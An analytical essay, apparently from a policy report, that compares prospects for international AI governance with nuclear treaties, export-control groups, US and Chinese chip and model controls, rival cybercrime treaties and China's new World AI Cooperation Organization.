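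The nuclear ban treaty (TPNW) has kept attracting members. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counts 101 states and nine consensus decisions at the conference. But no nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty or reduced its arsenal because of it. The treaty seems to have had less effect than the mine ban, probably because the nuclear powers and most of their allies base their defence strategies on nuclear weapons. A ban on the most advanced AI that neither Washington nor Beijing helped to write would face similar resistance if both believed their security depended on that AI.

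The rivals wrote the NPT together, and it brought inspections to nearly every country without nuclear weapons but required little of the countries that had them. The 2017 ban requires nuclear states to give up all their nuclear weapons, but it binds none of them because none has joined.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit the superpowers' own arsenals. That exemption made agreement possible in the 1960s, and the treaty still made the world safer by keeping the number of nuclear states small. A similar exemption would be much harder to defend for AI, because an accident or a loss of control could begin with the leading American or Chinese developers. A treaty that let them carry on as before would miss much of the danger.

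The nuclear states could also draw a lasting line between countries that had tested a bomb by the end of 1966 and those that had not, because building a bomb from scratch still takes years and large, unusual factories. Any line based on what AI models can do would need constant revision, because developers elsewhere soon match last year's best model at a lower price. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend that an AI institution have enough technical expertise to adapt its rules quickly.

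They also think any agreement on AI needs verification, given the technology's strategic value. They contrast the nuclear inspections with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated that convention with a programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it. The United States later rejected proposed checks, partly because they might expose companies' confidential information. AI developers would have the same worry about inspectors examining their models.

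Inspectors could count some of what AI requires, because advanced chips come from a few factories and large data centres use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. But the same chips can run a translation service or train a dangerous model, and an inspector would have to examine the computation itself to tell which.

Nuclear accounting fails when inspectors lack access. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. Accounting for trained AI models would be harder. Inspectors in Iran know what they are looking for, and the uranium can be in only one place at a time. If someone copies a model, the original stays on the developer's servers,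 so a stocktaking would find nothing missing.

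## Did states kept out of export-control groups adopt the controls anyway?

Groups of supplier countries list the pumps, steel alloys and other goods that customs officers should stop at the border, which a treaty against nuclear weapons doesn't specify. The members meet in private and promise to sell the listed goods only under certain conditions. Each group chooses its own members, and China and India both spent decades outside most of them. These groups are therefore a closer match for an AI forum that excludes rivals than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which almost any country could join.

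### Denying technology and sharing rules

The oldest group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was set up by the United States and its allies in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and soon also from China. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country generally needed the consent of all the others. The Soviet Union could not have ended the embargo by adopting the same controls, because the members wanted to keep it technologically behind regardless of how it controlled its own exports. It responded by copying Western designs, including IBM's computers, and by buying restricted goods illegally. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of Toshiba and a Norwegian company sold it machine tools for making ship propellers, which American officials believed made Soviet submarines quieter.

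Members of the four later groups want outsiders to follow their rules, because one exporter that sells what members refuse to sell can defeat the controls. The groups publish their control lists, which any government may adopt. Outside states have no say over the lists and do not receive the information members share about suspicious buyers.

| Group | Founded | Entry rule | Russia | China | India |
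|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Consensus; members consider export controls and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent | Founder, as the Soviet Union | Joined 2004 | Applied 2016; not admitted |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological) | 1985 | Consensus; working export controls and membership of the two weapons conventions | Not a member | Not a member | Joined 2018 |
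| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Consensus; working export controls and a good record on missile sales | Joined 1995 | Applied 2004; not admitted | Joined 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) | 1996 | Consensus; the state makes or exports such goods and controls them properly | Founder | Not a member | Joined 2017 |

Because all four decide by consensus, a single member can keep a candidate out however much the candidate reforms.

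The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group while CoCom was still denying it computers. Both arrangements lasted for the rest of the Cold War, so a state can refuse to sell a rival one technology and still work with it to keep a different technology from other states.

Admitting a rival can also make it harder to update the controls. CoCom closed in 1994, and Russia, formerly its main target, helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement two years later. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia reportedly used the group's consensus rule to hold up additions to its control list. In 2024 the United States and several other members adopted matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the group.

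### China's missile promises

China had commercial reasons to sell what the groups wanted to restrict. The Congressional Research Service briefing *China* (2026) quotes a 1983 US intelligence estimate that China had been exporting nuclear materials without international inspection since 1981, "mainly to earn hard currency". In the following years, China sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

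The G7 governments founded the missile group in 1987. Its members agreed to refuse almost all sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly what a simple nuclear warhead requires. China had no part in writing this rule. It accepted the rule in stages, and American pressure accompanied each one:

1. In 1991 Washington imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan. China promised to observe the group's guidelines, and in March 1992 Washington lifted the sanctions.
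2. In 1993 the United States found that China had broken the promise and imposed sanctions again. In October 1994 China agreed to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold, and Washington removed the sanctions once more.
3. In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of controlled items. The United States waived penalties for past transfers and offered to resume talks on letting Chinese rockets launch American satellites.
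4. China published its missile list in August 2002, the day before a senior American official arrived in Beijing. Its contents closely followed the group's own list. China issued similar regulations on chemical and biological goods that autumn.

China thus took about a decade to turn its first promise into law. It applied to join the missile group in 2004, but the members did not reach consensus, partly because they doubted that Beijing controlled its companies. They had some reason for doubt, since the State Department had imposed missile sanctions on the state arms company NORINCO in September 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The department then repeatedly waived the part of the sanctions that banned imports of other Chinese government products.

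### Inside one group, outside another

The nuclear group admitted China in the same year, so China's conduct since then can be compared between a field where it became a member and one where it did not.

The 2026 briefing reports an official American judgement that the Chinese government no longer takes a direct part in nuclear proliferation or in transfers of complete missile systems. But private and state-owned Chinese companies have continued to supply foreign missile programmes. The State Department found that in 2018 Chinese entities were still supplying items on the missile group's list to programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. In 2022 American officials raised a number of cases with Beijing, most of which remained unresolved a year later. In April 2026 the department called entities in China Iran's primary source for a range of equipment used in its missile programme.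 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that when a government fails to stop such trade for more than twenty years, "over time it becomes a choice".

China's nuclear exports to Pakistan have also remained in dispute since China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines forbid building reactors in a country that, like Pakistan, keeps some of its nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. China has contracted for five power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. The United States accepts the first two because China signed those contracts before it joined the group. China argues that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covers the later ones too. The reactors are under international inspection, which makes them less dangerous than the bomb design and enrichment magnets that China supplied before it joined. But they are government projects, and the group has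 been unable to stop them. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department also restricted exports to a Chinese company for contributing to Pakistan's uninspected nuclear activities.

The comparison slightly favours admission, since more missile transfers than nuclear ones have been reported. But missile components are harder to control than reactors, because a missile programme can buy metals, gyroscopes and chemicals from small private firms, while only a few large state companies can build a nuclear power station. China also made its largest improvements in nuclear exports in 1996 and 1997, seven years before it entered the nuclear group. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from American sanctions announcements, which depend on what American intelligence detects and what the government chooses to publish. The State Department's annual compliance reports for 2024 and 2025 did not cover Chinese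 missile transfers, although another of its reports did.

### India followed the lists from outside

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters began meeting the next year, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to prevent another such case. For three decades they sold India little nuclear equipment.

India nevertheless had a better record as an exporter than China. The United States sanctioned a few Indian companies and scientists, but the Indian government never assisted another country the way China assisted Pakistan. In 2005 India passed a law against exporting materials for weapons of mass destruction. That July it promised President George W. Bush that it would match its export-control lists to those of the nuclear and missile groups. It also agreed to separate its civilian reactors from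 its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

In return, the United States persuaded the nuclear group to grant the September 2008 waiver, which exempted India from the group's main condition for sales. In 2010 Barack Obama also offered to support India's membership of all four groups.

India entered three of the groups between June 2016 and January 2018, but members considered more than its merits. Italy held up India's entry to the missile group in 2015, reportedly over India's detention of two Italian marines accused of killing fishermen, and India joined a month after the second marine went home. China blocked India's 2016 application to the nuclear group on the ground that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also wanted a single rule for all states outside the treaty, which would have helped its partner Pakistan.

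India has kept its nuclear export controls since then, although it is still outside that group. This is fairly good evidence that an excluded state can follow others' rules for a long time, even with little prospect of joining. But the waiver gave India most of the practical benefits of membership, and it would risk losing them if it began selling enrichment equipment. Unlike China, India also had no ally that badly needed the exports the rules prohibited.

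### What persuaded them

| Change | Position at the time | What others threatened or offered |
|---|---|---|
| China's missile promises, 1992 and 1994 | Outside the missile group | An end to American sanctions |
| China's nuclear export rules, 1996–97 | Outside the nuclear group | Threatened sanctions; access to American reactors |
| China's missile list, 2002 | Outside, but interested in joining | Sanctions waivers; satellite launches |
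| India's law and lists, 2005–08 | Outside all four groups | Civilian nuclear trade; later, membership |

Both countries made all of these changes as non-members. This suggests that exclusion alone achieved little. India had been outside the nuclear group for thirty years when it promised to follow the group's lists, and it did so only after the United States offered something in return. The pattern doesn't show that membership is useless, because candidates have to reform before joining.

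The sanctions that moved the Chinese government also gave it a way to get them lifted. In 1992 and 1994 Beijing knew what it had to promise and what it would receive in return. Since the early 2000s Washington has mostly punished individual companies, and adding another company to a list offers the Chinese government nothing for enforcing the rules better. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, written before China entered the nuclear group, observed that the pressures of the early 1990s had weakened. But China's restraint might have grown anyway, because by the late 1990s it was earning far more from ordinary trade and had less need of money from missile sales.

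The prospect of joining probably also encouraged states to adopt the controls, but it is a weak incentive if a state doubts that the members will admit it in return. China wrote much of the missile group's control list into its own law and was refused membership two years later. The members had good reasons to refuse, but they then had no larger reward to offer China for better enforcement.

### Are the groups discriminatory?

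China has long complained that a few mostly Western countries decide in private what everyone else may buy. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation for peaceful uses of technology. The resolution expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urged states not to maintain restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. More than fifty states voted against it, including the United States and most of its allies.

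The suppliers reply that they refuse only a small share of sales, that their lists are public, and that a country is more likely to receive advanced technology if sellers trust it not to pass the technology on. They also point to Resolution 1540, which the Security Council, including China, adopted unanimously in April 2004. It requires every state to maintain effective export controls on goods related to weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't require states to copy the groups' lists, but a government that needs a list quickly has few other models.

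The Chinese complaint is partly justified. The entry process is not a neutral test of export controls if a dispute over two marines can delay a candidate. The nuclear group also waived its rules for India, a friend of the United States, and not for Pakistan. Its members can answer that nobody in India did anything like A. Q. Khan's sales of enrichment technology. But China has used the consensus rule against India, which suggests that it objects more to being left out of closed groups than to the groups themselves.

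### American chip controls

On AI, the United States began by trying to deny China the technology. Its rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that in such technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Keeping a lead was also CoCom's purpose. The United States named no safety rule that China could adopt to have the controls lifted.

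The controls have changed many times. In October 2023 the Biden administration closed a loophole that had let Nvidia sell slightly slower chips designed for China. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have regulated chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Trump stopped sales of another Nvidia chip made for China, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December he said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue.

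Reports in 2026 gave mixed signals about US export controls on China. A weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities reported in June that Washington had put off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies to its list of restricted buyers. In August it summarised the American export-control agency's annual report for 2025, which described tighter licensing for China and efforts to coordinate with allies on chipmaking equipment. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) said in October that the chip controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese rivals were finding ways to narrow the gap.

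### "Trusted partners" and American models

In June 2026 Washington extended export controls from chips to AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that an order sent by letter on 12 June required a licence for any foreign person to access Anthropic's models. Officials had heard that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was the first time American officials had used export controls to limit foreign access to a frontier model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

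The letter treated France and Japan the same as China, which alarmed the allies. Four days later the G7 leaders, meeting in Évian, France, discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American models despite the ban (Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). The partners might be countries or companies. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes sources who described the scheme as a way to keep China from catching up with American and European technology. The scheme would also have helped the partners defend their computer networks.

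The scheme became unnecessary when the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Four days earlier, it had exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Anthropic described the first recipients as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the French president expected progress within weeks. Progress did come in that time, but through the general lifting of controls rather than a G7 agreement.

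If governments choose partners for such a scheme by alliance, it will work like CoCom, and excluded states will try to build or steal what they can't buy. If they instead publish conditions for access to the models, such as protecting them from theft and controlling dangerous uses, any government could see what it had to do. Access could then give excluded states a reason to adopt the controls, as civilian nuclear trade did for India. The discussion at Évian was closer to the first approach. Even a well-designed offer would have limited appeal to China, which has capable models of its own.

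### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and 17 in solar power and biotechnology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives the official case. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The bans would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or central government functions. Some AI chip designs that stack or closely package their parts would need licences. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the best models are a main target.

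The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, for example of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. This closely resembles the American worry about Mythos. If China restricted such systems for that reason, it would be following a norm against spreading dangerous AI capabilities, even though no group had admitted it as a member or asked it to comply.

There is also a good deal of evidence that China uses export controls as a weapon. Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* recounts that on 29 September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025)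 notes that China claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, in terms similar to American rules. China later suspended controls from that package, although Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* advised companies to prepare for their return. Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that when China barred sales of dual-use goods to ten American entities in June 2026, its ministry cited international non-proliferation duties. Chinese officials can therefore use the supplier groups' language to describe what is probably retaliation.

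The AI draft only partly fits this pattern. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, distinguishes two Chinese export-control systems. Beijing has used the first, based on a 2020 law, to retaliate in trade disputes. The AI draft would amend the second, a catalogue of civilian technologies that has operated quietly since 2001. China published the draft three weeks after a friendly summit in Washington, and a spokesperson said it targeted no particular country. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society still warned that the United States might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

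A third explanation, that China is protecting a commercial lead, fits the draft better than a shared norm or retaliation. In July 2025 China added battery technologies to the same catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interpreted this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. The new draft includes advanced solar cells, which can't be used to attack a power grid. Cui, the trade scholar, told Global Times that the catalogue would help prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's best technology.

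The exemptions also make sense for a country that wants foreign customers, but they are poor choices for preventing misuse. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, whereas the American letter treated remote access as an export. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences, even though anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Chinese officials might still refuse a licence for a very dangerous model. In July, Trivium China analysts discussing reported talks between the ministry and AI companies listed security risk alongside competitiveness among Beijing's priorities. How officials apply the final rules, particularly to models whose weights a company wants to publish, will be better evidence of their motives than the draft is.

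### Does denial help or hurt safety talks?

Chinese writers regularly argue, as in the Qiushi essay, that a government won't discuss its most sensitive technology with a country trying to hold that technology back. China has also broken off security talks over unrelated grievances. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Chip controls have not had that effect so far. China attended the Bletchley summit soon after Washington tightened the controls in October 2023, and controls on the best chips were in force when the two countries reached their later understandings on nuclear weapons and AI incidents. In September 2026 China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)). The superpowers similarly negotiated arms treaties while CoCom was operating. But all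 of these AI agreements were undemanding. An agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would need much more trust, and Beijing might well suspect the inspectors of looking for ways to tighten the embargo.

The opposite argument is that the controls give Washington something to trade. The record of the 1990s supports this, since China made its missile promises when it could get specific sanctions lifted. To use chips the same way, the United States would have to say which safety measures would earn China which chips, and it has not. When it allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, its commerce secretary tied the decision to a deal on rare earths, and the later terms for the H200 brought revenue but no promise to test models.

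China also has more bargaining power than it did in 1992, when it had little to withhold from the United States. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean institute, cites estimates that China refines about 91 percent of the world's rare earths for magnets and makes 94 percent of permanent magnets. Beijing can therefore ask for chips in exchange for magnets without offering anything on safety.

Offering chips in return for better testing would carry a risk that offering satellite launches would not, because a Chinese developer could use the extra chips to train more powerful models. Whether the exchange made the world safer would depend on the quality of the testing and on whether Washington could stop the supply if China broke its word.

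## Do states left out build rival forums?

China and India responded to their exclusion from the supplier groups mainly by bargaining with Washington, and neither founded a competing group. Other governments that disliked a forum have started their own, and a popular rival forum can reduce the number of states that follow the original rules.

### Why governments start competing institutions

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane argue in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) that governments unhappy with an institution they can't change from within sometimes take the issue to another existing body or build a new institution to challenge the old one's rules. They call building a new institution for this purpose competitive regime creation.

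A government can build a rival forum even if no one has excluded it. For example, Germany had belonged to the International Energy Agency since the 1970s, but it led the effort to create the International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009, because it thought the older agency neglected renewable power. A member that keeps losing arguments has much the same motive as an outsider, so admitting a rival doesn't remove the risk of a competing forum.

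Admitting outsiders can also cause the founders to leave. Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl (2024), in *The Cooptation Dilemma*, describe a three-stage cycle. A leading power first creates exclusive institutions, which it can control but outsiders contest. To quiet the opposition, it admits the more powerful outsiders and gives them a say in return for their support. It then loses control and turns to new institutions with fewer members. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues think liberal powers suffer most from this, because fair procedures give illiberal states a say over liberal policies.

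Their case is world trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did not exclude countries for being protectionist, as Gilligan pointed out, but the largest traders settled most bargains among themselves. Developing countries objected and got their own UN trade conference in 1964. The founders admitted many more states over the following decades. China joined in 2001 and Russia in 2012, after the agreement had become the World Trade Organization (WTO). Brazil and India also gained places in the small group that negotiated the main compromises.

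The next round of global talks stalled in 2008, partly over a dispute between India and the United States about protecting farmers. The United States put more effort into smaller agreements, such as a Pacific trade pact that left out China. It also blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues note that Joe Biden kept blocking appointments after Trump left office, so Trump's dislike of international bodies can't fully explain the policy.

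The order of events fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. American politicians were also responding to China's growing economic power and to voters who had lost factory jobs. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues treat such explanations as compatible with their theory, or even as part of it, which makes the theory hard to disprove. Trump's withdrawal from the Pacific pact in 2017 is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because the pact was the kind of exclusive club that the third stage predicts.

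China changed its conduct to join the World Trade Organization. It negotiated for fifteen years, revised many laws, and cut its average tariff from about 15 percent in 2001 to below 10 percent, though its trading partners still complain about its subsidies. If the theory is right, admitting China brought some compliance but also reduced the founder's support for the system.

AI diplomacy's path from the allies' texts of 2023 and 2024 to the open summit in Paris in February 2025, and then to Pax Silica that December, only superficially resembles the whole cycle. China had gained no control over the summits that Washington could resent, and American policy changed because the presidency changed hands.

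### Two treaties on cybercrime

Cybercrime is a closer parallel to AI because one group of governments wrote a treaty, a power that had not taken part promoted another, and both treaties now exist. The Council of Europe began drafting its Convention on Cybercrime in 1997, and four non-members, the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa, took part. The convention opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Countries that join it must outlaw acts such as breaking into a computer, give their police powers to collect electronic evidence, and help one another's investigations.

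Russia belonged to the Council of Europe when the Budapest Convention on cybercrime opened for signature and could have signed it, so it excluded itself. It objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another member state without asking that state's government, as long as someone entitled to disclose the data consents. In 2000, FBI agents had lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded their passwords and copied files from computers in Russia. The clause would not have covered this, since nobody consented, but it raised the same worry about foreign investigators bypassing the Russian government. In 2005 Vladimir Putin authorised his officials to sign the convention with a statement of concern about the clause, and in 2008 he withdrew the authorisation.

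China did not help draft the Budapest Convention. Because it is also outside the Council of Europe, it could join only if every existing party agreed to invite it. India has given its absence from the drafting as a reason for staying out. Brazil used to make the same complaint but joined in 2022, so the grievance doesn't have to be permanent.

Russia spent more than a decade trying to get a different treaty. A UN crime congress failed to agree on one in 2010, and Russia circulated its own draft in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the European Union's members voted against, but they took part when the talks began in 2022 and changed the text a great deal. Negotiators dropped offences Russia had proposed, such as extremism and the justification of Nazism, which governments could easily have used against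 political speech. In the last session, Iran asked for a vote on deleting a clause against using the treaty to suppress human rights, and lost 102 to 23.

The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Who could negotiate | Council of Europe members and four partners | All UN members |
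| Who can join | Council members and the four partners; others need a unanimous invitation | Any state |
| Support | About 80 parties by 2025, including the United States, Japan and Brazil | 72 signatories in Hanoi, including Russia, China, Britain and the EU, but not the United States or India |
| Legal force | In force since 2004 | Needs 40 ratifications |
| Main offences | Hacking, intercepting or damaging data, computer fraud, child sexual abuse material, copyright infringement | Mostly the same without copyright, plus grooming children, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds |
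| Sharing electronic evidence | For any crime | For the treaty's own offences and any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Data stored abroad | Police may obtain it with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it | No such clause |
| Safeguards | Police powers must respect human rights and be proportionate | Similar limits, plus the clause Iran tried to delete and a right to refuse requests aimed at someone's political opinions |

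On paper, the UN treaty protects rights at least as well as the older Budapest Convention, and it allows evidence-sharing for fewer crimes. The danger is that any government can join it, whereas Budapest members can decline to invite a government whose courts they distrust. A government that punishes insults to its leader with five years in prison could class such an insult as a serious crime and ask another member for a critic's messages. A democracy would probably refuse, but a government with similar laws might not. Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the treaty largely for this reason.

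The rival treaty has done little visible damage to the Budapest Convention, which had 64 parties at the end of 2019, when the UN voted to start talks on the rival, and gained about 16 more over the next five years or so. Western governments may have recruited harder because they feared the rival treaty. But a country that dislikes the convention's clause on data stored abroad can now cooperate with others without accepting it, so India has less reason to join than before.

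The UN treaty brought many of the older rules to states that had never accepted them, because its drafters took most of the core offences and police powers almost directly from the Budapest text. When Russia and China signed it in Hanoi, they endorsed definitions that the Council of Europe had written 24 years earlier. This adoption is shallow, because both countries had already made hacking a crime and the treaty doesn't bind a signatory until it ratifies. Real compliance would mean helping foreign police, but American officials have long accused Russia of tolerating ransomware gangs that leave Russian victims alone. The treaty also lets a government refuse to extradite its own citizens as long as it considers prosecuting them itself.

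Western governments got this result by negotiating in a forum they had voted against creating. If they had boycotted it, Russia's list of offences would have had a much better chance of being adopted.

### China's organisation for AI

No major Western government has signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), so none will have a vote on its rules. WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The declaration called for respect for national sovereignty, an equal right to develop AI and a larger voice for developing countries, and opposed exclusive groups. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a standing organisation in Shanghai, along with a thirteen-point action plan.

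On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The signatories include ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended, although Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that the organisation is outside the UN system.

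Eight more countries signed at the end of July. They were Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that there were now 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. Only one more country had therefore signed since July, which is slow for a body meant to be global.

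According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the organisation is open to all sovereign states. If so, the United States and its allies have excluded themselves. Several members also take part in Western-led forums. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe.

Voting rules matter more than usual here because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. The other members could in principle outvote China if each had one vote, but probably not if votes depended on contributions. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement covers legal status and aims but not voting. In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a bulletin for European standards bodies, reported that the organisation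 was still settling its leadership and governance.

On safety, the ministry's summary mentions developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body for former Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Neither account mentions testing models before release, reporting incidents or restricting dangerous uses. Work on standards might eventually produce a common safety test, but support for open-source AI makes safety harder to ensure, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

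Observers disagree about whether the organization will compete with Western rule-making. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes it as part of a race between the United States and China to set the world's norms. At CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, one contributor called Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe, while the research fellow Veronika Blablová suggested that it might be wrong to start by viewing the organization mainly as a norm-setting body. She may well be right, since most of its members have no advanced AI developers to regulate, and Guo described its priorities as practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

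### Measuring how far apart the bodies are

The best attempt to compare the organisation with its competitors came out a month before the signing. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI institutions and texts from their public documents. They gave each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how strongly it emphasises each of several principles, and combined five of these into an index:

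orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Negative scores mean that a body leans towards rights and safety, and positive scores that it leans towards sovereignty and development. A second score measures breadth of membership, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. A third measures formalisation from 0 to 5, based on whether the body has a founding charter, permanent staff, its own money, a way of taking decisions and a fixed list of members.

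| Institution or text | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
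| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only the proposed organisation and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. They see this as the start of a second centre of AI governance.

The gap depends partly on how Guey and colleagues built the index. It has three principles on the positive side and two on the negative, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1. That is the score of UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every country. The researchers place it near the centre, but its score is closer to that of China's 2023 initiative than to that of the UN dialogue. The subtraction also treats safety and development as opposites. A body that cared a lot about both would get the same score as one that cared about neither, so +2 doesn't show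 that the Chinese proposal neglects safety. The official action plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles.

Guey and colleagues also coded the organisation while it was still a proposal. They based its score on a founding statement, which tends to promise something to everyone, while several of the other scores came from negotiated legal texts. They acknowledge this limitation. The July agreement has since given the organisation a charter and a list of members, so its formalisation score should rise, and its orientation may change once it has a budget to divide.

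Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University, a state university in Beijing, and the fifth is in Rio de Janeiro. These affiliations are a reason to check their choices, especially their description of Western bodies as clubs that screen members by their values. They published the scores, so others can recode them.

They scored each body or text from 0 to 2 on its attention to closing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. None of the eight Western-led bodies and texts scored 2, and six scored 0. A government in Togo or Tanzania could therefore have a good reason to join the Chinese organisation even if it didn't care about China's exclusion from other forums.

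### Reaction or ambition?

If exclusion caused China to build its own organisation, a host could have prevented it with better invitations. The Chinese institute whose analysis PolicyCN summarises gives some support to this explanation, contrasting the organisation with an American approach of export controls and exclusive small groups. In June, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gave another motive, describing the project as an answer to developing countries' call to bridge the digital divide. Neither account is strong evidence of China's real motive, because complaining about exclusive groups and offering help both attract members.

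The dates mostly support ambition, rather than exclusion, as China's motive. China's national AI plan called for an active part in global AI governance in 2017, two years before the OECD agreed its AI principles and three before a group of mostly rich countries founded the Global Partnership on AI. Research by Huw Roberts and others in 2021, which Guey and colleagues cite, found that Beijing had long wanted to set rules for AI rather than follow other countries' rules. When Xi announced the 2023 initiative, China had already been invited to the Bletchley summit. China had also signed the Paris statement by the time Li proposed the organisation, and it continued with the plan after the New Delhi summit, which had not excluded it.

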